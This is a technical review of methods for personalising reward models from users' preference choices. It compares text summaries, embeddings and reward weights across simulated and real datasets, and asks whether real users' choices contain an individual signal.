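A choice between two responses reveals less than an edit, which at least shows what the user wanted changed. If Ines picks the short answer about eggs, she may have liked its length, its tone or the fact that it gave the time in minutes. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution, and it is worse because they often have only 5 to 15 choices per user.

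The SynthesizeMe method first gives a language model one of Ines's prompts and the two responses, with no other information about her. The model reasons about which response she might prefer and why, then predicts her choice. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the reasoning. It does this for ten random subsets of her choices, then keeps the set of surviving explanations that best helps the model predict other choices it has held back.

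Next, the model turns the surviving explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. The researchers used an automatic search on PRISM users to find the instruction for writing personas, then reused that instruction for people in another dataset. Finally, the system repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt and selects the past choices that work best as examples. The finished profile contains the persona and these examples.

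Testing explanations against choices is a sensible way to reject bad ones, but an explanation can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong. With two responses to choose from, a random guess passes the first filter half the time. The second filter is also weak when data are scarce. Suppose the system holds back three choices and all ten sets of explanations are useless, so that each prediction is an independent coin toss. The chance that at least one set predicts all three correctly is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%, and the system would then write Ines's persona from explanations that passed by luck.

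The examples protect against this to some extent, because they show the model what Ines chose. With the largest model Ryan and colleagues tested, examples alone predicted choices at least as well as examples combined with a written persona. This counts against the idea that the persona contributes most of the predictive accuracy, but Ines can check a paragraph about herself more easily than a few old conversations.

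### Summaries trained to predict

SynthesizeMe selects among explanations but doesn't train the model that writes them, whereas *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains its summariser. The summariser receives 50 of a person's past actions, such as watching and rating films, and writes a short summary. A second, frozen language model reads only the summary and picks the person's next film from four options. The summariser receives a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a smaller reward for keeping the summary short. A penalty for straying from the original model helps keep the text readable.

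Training the summariser this way improved predictions of the next item by an average of 13.4% over the same model before training. The summaries also worked better than the full list of activities and were about 74% shorter. They helped on 16 of 19 tasks and datasets not covered in training, which suggests that they captured something general about people's tastes, though not necessarily which answers people prefer.

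Nam and colleagues apply the same idea to choices between responses in Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). They also train the prediction model instead of freezing it. Let c be Ines's past conversations and π_θ the summariser, a language model with parameters θ. One step of training works as follows.

1. The summariser reads c and writes a summary z, here a piece of text.
2. The reward model r_φ, with parameters φ, scores two responses to another prompt, A (which Ines chose) and B (which she rejected), with z in its input.
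3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that Ines would choose A.
4. The logarithm of that probability becomes the summariser's reward, and training makes summaries that earn high rewards more likely.
5. The summariser then stays fixed while the reward model trains to predict the same choices from the summaries.

The steps repeat with new users and choices. Both models therefore minimise the same loss:

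L(φ, θ) = −average of log sigmoid( r_φ(A | z) − r_φ(B | z) ), with z drawn from π_θ(· | c)

This is close to the first term of the VPL objective, with text in place of a list of numbers. VPL can trace a prediction error back through z to adjust its encoder. PLUS can't trace errors back through a choice of words, and it can score a summary only once it is complete. It therefore uses reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the summariser. The limit helps because the reward model keeps changing, so a summary that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn a lower one later.

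Suppose the summariser writes "enjoys cooking" about Ines. This gives the reward model no information about the length of answer she prefers, so it assigns a 50% probability to the short answer she chose about eggs, and the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the summary instead reads "wants short answers" and the reward model scores the short answer two points higher, the reward rises to −0.13. But on a medical question where she chose the longer answer, the same summary lowers the probability of her choice to 12% and the reward to −2.13.

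Adding "except on medical questions" would raise the medical reward by 2 points, to −0.13. If one in ten of her questions is medical, the exception adds 0.2 to the average reward. If one in a hundred is, it adds 0.02, which may be too little for training to ever favour the extra words. PLUS can easily express exceptions, but its training rewards them in proportion to how often they matter, so it can leave out a rare one however much Ines cares about it.

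Nam and colleagues use the Pets data, where users disagree about dogs and cats, to show why training the summariser helps. An untrained summariser described one user as someone who "prefers short, factual information" and dislikes detailed anecdotes. The responses this user chose may well have been short, but only by chance, and the summary didn't mention which animal the user preferred. Another summary listed playfulness and affection, which apply to both cats and dogs.

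After training, a summary described a user's interest as "information about cat behavior and properties, excluding topics related to dogs or human effects". It named the right animal, although "human effects" looks like another accident. The untrained examples show the worst cases, and untrained summaries still led to the right prediction about 96% of the time on this simple task. Training mattered more on harder data, and small models trained together outperformed a reward model trained on summaries from GPT-4o.

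Unlike VPL's encoder, the PLUS summariser can also work from ordinary conversations, with little loss of accuracy in Nam and colleagues' tests. Training still needs labelled pairs, but a new user doesn't have to provide any.

Because the two models are trained together, they could in principle develop a private code in which a phrase has an effect that no human reader would expect. To test whether the summaries also work outside the system, Nam and colleagues put them in the prompts of GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. An automatic judge based on users' survey ratings preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time. This suggests the summaries work partly through their ordinary meaning. But some summaries, such as one describing a preference for detailed, factual answers with clear explanations, would suit almost anyone. Without a comparison in which GPT-4o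 receives another user's summary, it's hard to tell how much of the 72% comes from tailoring answers to the individual.

### What the words leave open

Words such as "fairly brief" don't specify a length. One user who wants answers of about 30 words and another who wants about 150 might both describe their taste as "fairly brief". Their profiles would then be identical, and the agent would give them the same answers.

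In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a summary included a preference for "practical suggestions over lengthy explanations", and the answer shrank from 166 words to 56. The change is in the right direction, but a 120-word answer would fit the phrase just as well. Some learned summaries don't even give a direction. One for a PRISM user began with a preference for a balance between detail and brevity, which gives an agent no reason to change anything.

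Ines could write "under 60 words" instead. That limit may suit a question about eggs, but it would cut off a useful explanation of her pension. She probably wants a longer answer whenever the extra length is worth it. She can say so in a sentence, but the model then has to judge how much more useful an answer must be to justify each extra word, whereas a reward vector would include that trade-off as a number.

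Arora and colleagues had a similar problem when training a model to write LinkedIn profiles. The profiles kept getting longer because extra text tended to increase the reward. An instruction to keep them short slowed the growth but didn't control the length precisely. Adding a numerical penalty to the reward held the length at around 150 tokens.

Because the model determines how to apply the words, it may also apply them where they don't belong. One of Nam and colleagues' summaries described a user as valuing autonomy. When this user asked about the appeal of owning cats, GPT answered that a cat's autonomy might suit their "appreciation for independence". Ines could reasonably be annoyed if an answer about eggs began by mentioning her preference for brevity.

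The same freedom limits how portable a profile is. If the developer replaces the model, Ines's sentence carries over without retraining, but the new model may take "short" to mean 90 words where the old one took it to mean 40. She would then have to rewrite the sentence even though her preference hasn't changed.

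## Controlled comparisons of embeddings and text

Researchers who simulate users know exactly how those users differ, so inconsistent tastes can't explain a method's failure to predict their choices. Nam and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, comparing VPL, which infers an embedding from a user's labelled pairs, with PLUS, which trains a summariser to write text that helps predict the user's choices. They mostly used datasets that Poddar and colleagues had built for VPL.

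### The simulated tests

Pets again splits users evenly between dogs and cats. A harder version uses the same training data but tests on new users who choose between birds and rabbits. P2 is the version of UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, who value either helpfulness or honesty. P4 adds truthfulness and instruction-following. Nam and colleagues describe P4's users as caring about some subset of the four qualities, although the original dataset gave each user only one. As in the original experiments, they dropped UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agree. Training used about 2,000 examples for Pets, 10,000 for P2 and 40,000 for P4, and each method received two to four of a user's past choices.

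The researchers compared PLUS with six alternatives:

- a single shared reward model
- Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), which predicts an average and a spread for each response's reward but knows nothing about the user
- VPL, with an embedding of 512 numbers
- a reward model with the user's past choices pasted into its prompt
- a reward model that reads summaries from an untrained summariser
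- a reward model that reads the user's true preference, in a sentence such as "This user prefers cats over dogs"

The table gives pairwise accuracy for a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. The ± values are 95% intervals, though for unfamiliar pets the paper also calls them standard deviations.

| Method | Pets | P2 | P4 | Unfamiliar pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
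| Shared reward model | 44.2 ± 7.0 | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 53.5 ± 3.3 | 49.5 ± 6.5 |
| DPL | 46.2 ± 11.0 | 58.5 ± 1.7 | 55.2 ± 3.7 | 49.0 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 100 ± 0 | 58.4 ± 0.9 | 54.2 ± 5.8 | 44.8 ± 10.0 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 100 ± 0 | 59.6 ± 1.8 | 57.2 ± 1.0 | 72.5 ± 7.8 |
| Untrained summaries | 96.2 ± 4.1 | 59.9 ± 0.5 | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 10.0 |
| PLUS | 99.8 ± 0.9 | 69.4 ± 2.8 | 62.1 ± 0.7 | 93.7 ± 10.0 |
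| True preference in text | 100 ± 0 | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 70.6 ± 1.9 | 100 ± 0 |

On P2, PLUS predicts choices as well as a reward model that is given each user's true preference, but on P4 it closes only half the gap between the shared model and that model. That makes sense because a P2 summary only has to identify which of two types the user is, and a single past choice can be enough. On P4 the same choice may fit several types, so a few examples leave more doubt about the user.

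VPL handles cats and dogs perfectly but does no better than guessing on birds and rabbits. Its encoder learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, and training gave it no basis for placing someone who likes birds. A reward model that has learned to match summaries with responses can still use a summary that mentions birds. Untrained summaries reached 85.8%, and their interval overlaps with that of PLUS, so most of the advantage here seems to come from using text rather than from training the summaries.

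This test suits text particularly well because a preference for birds is easy to name. The datasets lack preferences that users can't put into words, which are the main argument for embeddings. They also lack rules with exceptions, like Ines's, so they don't test the main advantage claimed for text either.

### Small trained models against GPT-4o

Nam and colleagues also tested whether using a stronger model to write the summaries could replace training the summariser. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on summaries written by GPT-4o, and it scored 59.3% on P2, no better than with summaries from an untrained 3-billion-parameter model (59.7%). Training that small summariser together with a reward model of only 0.5 billion parameters gave 69.4%. Training the summariser alone, with a fixed reward model, gave at most 53.5%.

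The likely explanation is that GPT-4o had no indication of which differences between users mattered. It was prompted to summarise the user's preferences in under 50 words, with no mention of helpfulness or honesty. It could have described tone or structure accurately and still left out the only difference between the users. The trained summariser had thousands of examples from which to learn that difference.

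Telling GPT-4o which four qualities mattered might have closed much of this gap. Nam and colleagues don't report trying this, though it would have been a more informative test than adding the list to the PLUS summariser's input. That improved PLUS by only about one point, probably because it had already learned the list. A real population's preferences don't reduce to such a short list, so it's hard to know how much joint training would help there.

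The P4 result is also much weaker. GPT-4o's summaries scored 60.8%, against 61.8% for the small jointly trained models. With 2,000 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The evidence that small trained models beat GPT-4o therefore comes from P2.

### Why the embedding scored so low

On P2, VPL scored about the same as the shared model. The better explanation seems to be posterior collapse, which Kim and Kim found in VPL on both UltraFeedback datasets. Nam and colleagues suggest instead that compressing a user's history into a fixed-length vector loses information, but a P2 user's type is a single yes-or-no fact, and VPL had 512 numbers to store it in. They tried several learning rates and batch sizes for VPL, but they don't list any change to β, the weight of its penalty term.

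In the original experiments, VPL scored about 75% on P2 with GPT-2 and 76.4% with Llama-2-7B, more than the 69.1% that Nam and colleagues got by stating the true preference. Different test pairs probably explain part of the gap, as with Kim and Kim's results.

The source of the past choices may matter too. Poddar and colleagues drew them from a fixed pool of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B. With 16 questions and two possible answers to each, an encoder could memorise what each of the 32 answers reveals about a user's type. Nam and colleagues say that the conversations in their UltraFeedback tests differ from those in training, so the encoder has to interpret choices it hasn't seen. An embedding may therefore work well with a short fixed survey even if it fails on more varied choices.

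The table shows how many points each method gained over the shared model in the same paper.

| Experiment | Language model | Method | Gain on P2 | Gain on P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | VPL | 24.9 | 8.0 |
| Nam and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion parameters | VPL | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Nam and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion parameters | PLUS | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Kim and Kim | Llama, 3 billion parameters | VPL | 0.1 | 0.0 |
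| Kim and Kim | Llama, 3 billion parameters | SPL, the repaired embedding | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Text still clearly leads on P2, but the repaired embedding comes within two points of it on P4. Neither paper evaluates the other's method, and Kim and Kim's shared model was already about five points more accurate on P2, which leaves less room for personalisation to improve it. The Llama figures from Nam and colleagues also come from single runs.

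PLUS also has the advantage of size, because its summariser adds 3 billion parameters to the reward model's 0.5 billion. But size alone doesn't explain the results. VPL with reward models of 3 billion parameters reached at most 59.4% on P2 and 58.1% on P4, below PLUS with the small reward model. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with past choices in their prompts reached at most 61.8% and 58.8%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) also finds that reward models make poor use of past comparisons in the prompt, and proposes updating some of the model's weights for each user instead.

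The experiment compares a trained model that writes text with a mostly frozen one that outputs an embedding, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from using text. A fairer test would train a language model of 3 billion parameters to read Ines's choices and output an embedding.

Nam and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, so they may have taken less care with a rival method than with their own. This is less of a concern here because they used the original VPL code, and two of them, Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques, had also worked on VPL.

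### Adding reward vectors

The PLUS experiments don't include reward vectors, although the simulated users in UltraFeedback suit them well. A user who cares only about honesty has a weight of 1 on honesty and 0 on everything else. Anyone with GPT-4's scores could predict that user's choices almost without error. Estimating those scores from the responses would be the hard part, since the small reward models predicted only about 70% of choices correctly even when they were given what the user valued.

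*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* compares VPL with several methods that learn reward features and user weights. All of them use the same language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the results average five runs. The paper also introduces a hybrid, VRF. Like VPL, it has an encoder that turns a user's past choices into a normal distribution. It then compares that distribution with K shared ones, each linked to a learned reward feature, and gives the closest ones the most weight:

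w_k = exp(−D_k / τ) / [ exp(−D_1 / τ) + … + exp(−D_K / τ) ]

D_k is the squared distance between the user's distribution and the k-th shared one, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest shared distribution. With two shared distributions at squared distances of 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The user's reward for a response is then the usual weighted sum. VRF therefore uses an embedding to compute a reward vector.

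The table gives average accuracy across users in the training data and new users. PersonalLLM, used here in its most diverse setting, has simulated users. The other two datasets contain choices by real people.

| Method | Representation | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | None | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | Embedding | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
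| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Weights over prototypes | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Weights over learned features | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | Embedding turned into weights | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

Weights beat the plain embedding on all three datasets, and VPL is less accurate than a shared model with no personalisation. But PAL and LoRe also lose to the shared model on PersonalLLM, where the users are supposed to be very diverse. One reason is that a method can learn its training users without learning how to adapt to others. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 94.4% on PersonalLLM users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones.

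VRF's own tests suggest that the choice of prior matters a good deal. VRF uses a mixture of its shared distributions, and replacing that mixture with the standard normal distribution used by VPL cut accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. This fits the idea that VPL's weakness comes from how it trains its embedding, and that another embedding could do better. As with PLUS, though, the results for all the competing methods come from the paper that introduced the winning one.

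*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) found that VPL outperformed the same weight-based methods. Each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts for a user, and was scored on how closely its pick matched a reference text for that user. VPL was the strongest of the methods that learn numerical user representations from labelled pairs, and the paper's new method only matched it. However, both the training labels and the final score depend on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. A method could therefore score well by predicting the wording of the reference text, even if it could not predict which answer the user would choose.

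The choice of language model can also determine which method scores best. *PerSPL* (2026) runs VPL on GPT-2 and PAL on OPT-350M, the small models used in their released code, while LoRe and most other methods use features from a much newer reward model. We can therefore learn little about embeddings from a low VPL score in that setting. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has a better design. Most of its numerical methods share features from a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and SynthesizeMe's written personas are given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. However, the model that supplies the features has already been trained on human preferences, and the personas get similar help only in a version with a fine-tuned reward model.

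### The same methods on real people

Nam and colleagues then trained the 0.5-billion-parameter reward models on choices by 1,000 people in PRISM. Each method used three of a person's past choices to predict their choices in a conversation held back from training. The researchers also tested the methods on 308 people who were not in the training data.

| Method | Known people, new conversations | New people |
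|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| DPL | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Untrained summaries | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The person's survey answers | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS has a small lead for known people, scoring 2.5 points above VPL and 1.1 points above DPL, which isn't given any information about who is choosing. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but with about 1,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so the lead over VPL is only suggestive.

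For new users, the two methods that ignore the user's identity score highest. Training the summariser lowered its score from 62.3% to 59.7%. Nam and colleagues think the dataset is too small for the variety of people in it, and that the shared models do well by predicting what most people like. These results favour giving a new user the shared model, although VRF narrowly beat a shared model on new PRISM users, by 61.6% to 60.2%.

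Many PRISM pairs probably also contain one answer that nearly everyone would prefer, which makes personalisation hard to measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) deals with this by pairing answers of similar general quality that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. It finds that leading reward models struggle on these pairs.

The summaries looked more useful in the prompts of larger models, but they helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-4.1. GPT-4o predicted the choices of new people correctly 65.9% of the time without a summary and 72.1% with one. On controversial topics with known people, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% on new people both with and without summaries, and gained only about three points on known people. Without any information about the user, it was more accurate on new people than every trained reward model in the table. The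 summaries may have helped GPT-4o partly by describing what people generally like, which a stronger model can predict without them.

The best-known PLUS result, a 72% win rate for GPT-4o's responses written with a summary, also comes from new PRISM users. With GPT-4.1 the win rate was 69%. The paper gives the number of prompts as two for each of 308 people (616 in total) in one place and as 906 in another. A reward model, rather than a person, judged the responses. It takes a person's survey answers as input, and the table shows that such a model predicts new people's actual choices only 62.3% of the time.

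A judge that weak shouldn't be able to produce a 72% win rate if its mistakes are random. Suppose people would really prefer the personalised answer in a share p of cases, and the judge is right 62.3% of the time whichever answer is better. The personalised answer then wins

0.623p + 0.377(1 − p)

of the comparisons, which is at most 62.3% even if people always prefer it. So either the judge is much more accurate on these pairs than on PRISM's own, or it systematically favours something that the summaries add, such as extra detail.

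## Do real users' choices contain a recoverable individual signal?

On PRISM, reward models that ignored who was choosing predicted new people's choices better than PLUS did. This fits the sceptical view that a good shared model already captures most of what current data can show about people's preferences, so representing the individual adds little. Kang calls the evidence for personalisation mixed and cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues, in which shared models often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers.

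A sceptic can accept that people's preferences differ and still doubt that their recorded choices reveal the differences. Ines may want short answers except on medical questions, but her choices may be too few or too careless to show it, or the answers she chose between may hardly differ in length. The question is whether a model personalised with the kind of data researchers now have can predict her choices better than a shared model trained on the same data. A comparison with a weaker baseline can't settle this, because training on a new dataset tends to improve predictions for everyone in it.

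### A benchmark that favours personalisation

Ryan and colleagues, who developed SynthesizeMe, also built PersonalRewardBench as a demanding but fair test of personalised reward models. It covers 854 people: 131 from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and 723 from PRISM. They kept only people with at least five labelled pairs. They then had GPT-4o-mini rate how much each question left to personal taste, and kept pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. For PRISM, they also dropped pairs where the person had rated the two answers almost equally.

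These filters remove many pairs with an obviously better answer, which a shared model would predict easily. The remaining pairs are probably a mixture of matters of taste and near ties. The researchers tested on 89 people in the Chatbot Arena part, where the median person has 7 pairs, and 378 in the PRISM part, where the median person has 22.

The table gives pairwise accuracy for Llama models of three sizes. "Prompted judge" means a language model that predicts the choice without further training. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) trains a small network on many people's choices to predict a person's next choice from embeddings of that person's earlier choices. Ryan and colleagues didn't run VPL or PAL on the largest model because of hardware limits.

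| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Prompted judge, best SynthesizeMe version | 54.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | – | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
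| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | – | 56.8% | 54.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned shared reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| The same, with written personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| The same, with personas and examples | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The shared model beats the best of GPO, VPL and PAL by 3 to 13 points in every column. The 95% intervals are wide for Chatbot Arena, about 5 points either way for the fine-tuned models, but under 2 points for PRISM.

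However, the shared model also had far more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The whole benchmark contains only 1,338 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 16,705 from PRISM, and the personalised methods learned only from its training users' pairs. Their low scores may therefore reflect a shortage of data as much as a shortage of individual signal. For a developer with many pooled choices but few from each person, the result still suggests fine-tuning a shared model before trying personalised methods.

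The last two rows of the table give a fairer comparison because they add personal information to the same fine-tuned model and training pairs. The better of the two versions beats the shared model in three of the six columns, always by less than the margin of error. This supports the sceptic, although the model had limited training in using personas. Only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training pairs and 59% of the PRISM pairs included a persona, because the other users had too little data.

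Other results from Ryan and colleagues suggest that choices contain some information about the person who made them. The largest prompted judge scored 54.4% on PRISM without any information about the person, 53.9% with demographic details and 57.8% with selected past choices. Some of the gain from past choices may not be specific to the person, since anyone's choices give the judge information about what PRISM participants tend to like.

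Comparing the personas with what people wrote about themselves gives stronger evidence. PRISM participants had described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model as a strong match for the right person's description 56.1% of the time, and for a random person's description about 46% to 47% of the time. But the personas draw on people's questions as well as their choices, so part of the match could come from how people ask.

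### Removing everything individual

Eldagla and colleagues designed a test that avoids the difference in training data. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), uses weights over learned reward features but splits each user's weights into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. After training, the researchers can set every δ_u to zero. This gives Ines and her neighbour the same scores without changing the rest of the model. The change in accuracy on unseen pairs measures how much the individual terms contributed.

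They ran this test on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. They kept only English conversations, then sampled 200 people from those with at least 50 usable pairs. The median person had 225 pairs, roughly ten times as many as in PRISM. Restricting the data to English may have removed some of the cultural variation the dataset was meant to capture.

The frozen reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of choices by itself, and RBD raised this to about 67%. Removing every individual term lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, with a spread of ±0.19 points across runs. Practically all of RBD's improvement therefore came from the direction that everyone shared.

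The penalty on the size of δ_u doesn't seem to explain why RBD's individual terms contributed so little. When the researchers tuned this penalty on validation data, they settled on the largest value in their initial grid, which suggests that the individual terms weren't helping. They then tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and the contribution stayed within noise each time. It also stayed within noise for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

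With a single reward feature, someone whose tastes are the reverse of most people's should get a negative total weight. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 people, five runs each). Negative weights should have been much more common if many people in the population disagreed as strongly as Ines and her neighbour do about eggs, and if the feature captured what they disagreed about.

Eldagla and colleagues also trained on 140 of the people, then adapted to the other 60 by fitting only a new δ_u for each person. The table gives averages over three runs.

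| Choices from each new person | Base reward model | Shared direction only | Adapted to the person | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adapting to the individual never improved on using the shared direction alone. With five choices, δ_u mostly fits noise, so the shared direction would have worked better for a new person. A stronger penalty would remove the loss but couldn't create a gain. The table also shows that comparing only with the base reward model can make few-shot adaptation look successful when it isn't. After five choices, the adapted model beats the base model by 1.6 points, but the shared direction alone beats it by 2.9.

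On PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices about as well as the direction of another randomly chosen person. The shared direction did well here too, with 63.3% accuracy against 59.0% for the base reward model.

The shared direction depends on the dataset, however, so it isn't a universal standard of quality. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted it separately to two halves of a larger Community Alignment sample, each half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own. But the direction fitted to PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base reward model's 63.6%. A shared model seems to need training data from the population and kind of task it will be used for. Much of what it learns may come from features of the dataset, such as which language models wrote the answers, as well as from the people.

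### The correction to LoRe

These results conflict with the 71.0% accuracy that Bose and colleagues report for their method, LoRe, on new people in PRISM, ten points above a shared model. Eldagla and colleagues trace the difference to a flaw in the code Bose and colleagues released, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response by finding the one without brackets, and testing didn't expose the flaw because the unseen test pairs had it too. With the flaw, accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, level with the base reward model.

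They also found an error in how the released code penalises features. LoRe can penalise features that differ from the pretrained model's scoring direction, but the code used a column from an internal layer in place of that direction. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both errors before comparing the two methods.

The formatting bug makes results from the released code unusable, but it doesn't fully account for the published figures. The 71.0% on PRISM is far below 98%, and a shared model trained on the same embeddings should have detected the brackets just as easily, yet Bose and colleagues report only 61.0% for it. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code or data. Eldagla and colleagues say Bose and colleagues told them privately that the bug caused the discrepancy, but outsiders can't check this correspondence, and the paper by Bose and colleagues contains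 no correction.

In the paper that introduced VRF, LoRe scored about 60% on PRISM, no better than a shared model, which gives some independent support for the lower figure. It therefore seems best to disregard the 71.0% unless someone reproduces it with clean data.

On Community Alignment, corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but about 61% of new ones, three percentage points below the base reward model. RBD predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to regularisation, the penalties that stop a model from memorising its data.

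They ran LoRe without its penalty and call this the most favourable setting for it, because the penalty pulls the features towards the pretrained scoring direction. That claim is hard to accept for Community Alignment, where the pretrained direction was more accurate than LoRe. A fairly tuned LoRe might have done no worse than the base reward model, though that still wouldn't be evidence of an individual signal.

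### Testing the test with planted preferences

A method that finds no individual signal might be bad at finding one. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users, each with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, such as confidence or formatting. Each user judged 240 pairs of answers, all drawn from the same pool of 1,200 answers. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different answers.

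In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices better than another user's did, by an average of 40 percentage points. The method can therefore use individual differences when they are large and consistent. On both real datasets, the difference between a user's own direction and another user's was about zero.

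These simulated users are very easy to learn from because their choices follow an exact weighted sum and the researchers dropped the pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. RBD still couldn't reliably tell the users apart. In related tests, the direction it recovered for a user was closest to that user's true direction only about half the time, though well above chance.

The second check used real PRISM responses. The researchers chose a direction in the embeddings and replaced the existing differences between responses along it with an artificial difference. They divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along this direction and gave each user 15 pairs. Accuracy was 0.54 without the artificial difference and 0.83 with it. A user's own direction then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction.

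This answers the objection that PRISM has too few choices per person for any signal to show, though the planted signal was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half as large as the typical total difference between two responses. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so if differences pointed equally in all directions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total. The planted signal was therefore about 32 times as large as that component.

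Real embeddings aren't that uniform, so the factor of 32 is only a rough guide. Even so, the check mainly rules out strong preferences that lie along a simple direction. Eldagla and colleagues say the data could still contain individual preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

### Disagreement that isn't taste

One explanation for the weak results is that people agree about most answers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the "room for personalization" as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's own choices. The gap is small if people agree with one another or if they often choose inconsistently.

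The researchers compared eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM uses existing reward models as simulated users. Real people labeled the Reddit summaries, and the researchers kept only the five most prolific labelers.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
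|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

On the two simulated datasets, a reward model with a learned embedding for each user and a separate reward model for each user performed best. When users strongly disagreed, methods differed by as much as 36%. On the Reddit summaries, the shared reward model performed about as well as every other method except one. That method prompted a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 with three of the user's past choices, and it performed close to chance on every dataset.

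The side effects followed a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately for each user. On the simulated datasets, its accuracy at predicting the user's preferences rose, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On the Reddit summaries, neither changed much.

People disagreed on half of the Reddit pairs, but this doesn't by itself show that there is room for personalisation, because disagreement can also come from noise. Suppose five people with identical tastes judge every pair. On half of the pairs, the better summary is obvious and they all choose it. On the other half, the summaries are so similar that each person effectively chooses at random.

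At least one person would then dissent on 47% of pairs, and at least two on 31%. Each person would agree with the majority 84% of the time, partly because their own vote helps decide the majority. These figures are close to the 49%, 27% and 81–87% in the table. No method could personalise predictions for these five people, and the best possible predictor would be right 75% of the time. The real annotators' disagreement statistics are therefore compatible with their having no individual tastes, though the match doesn't prove that they were tossing coins.

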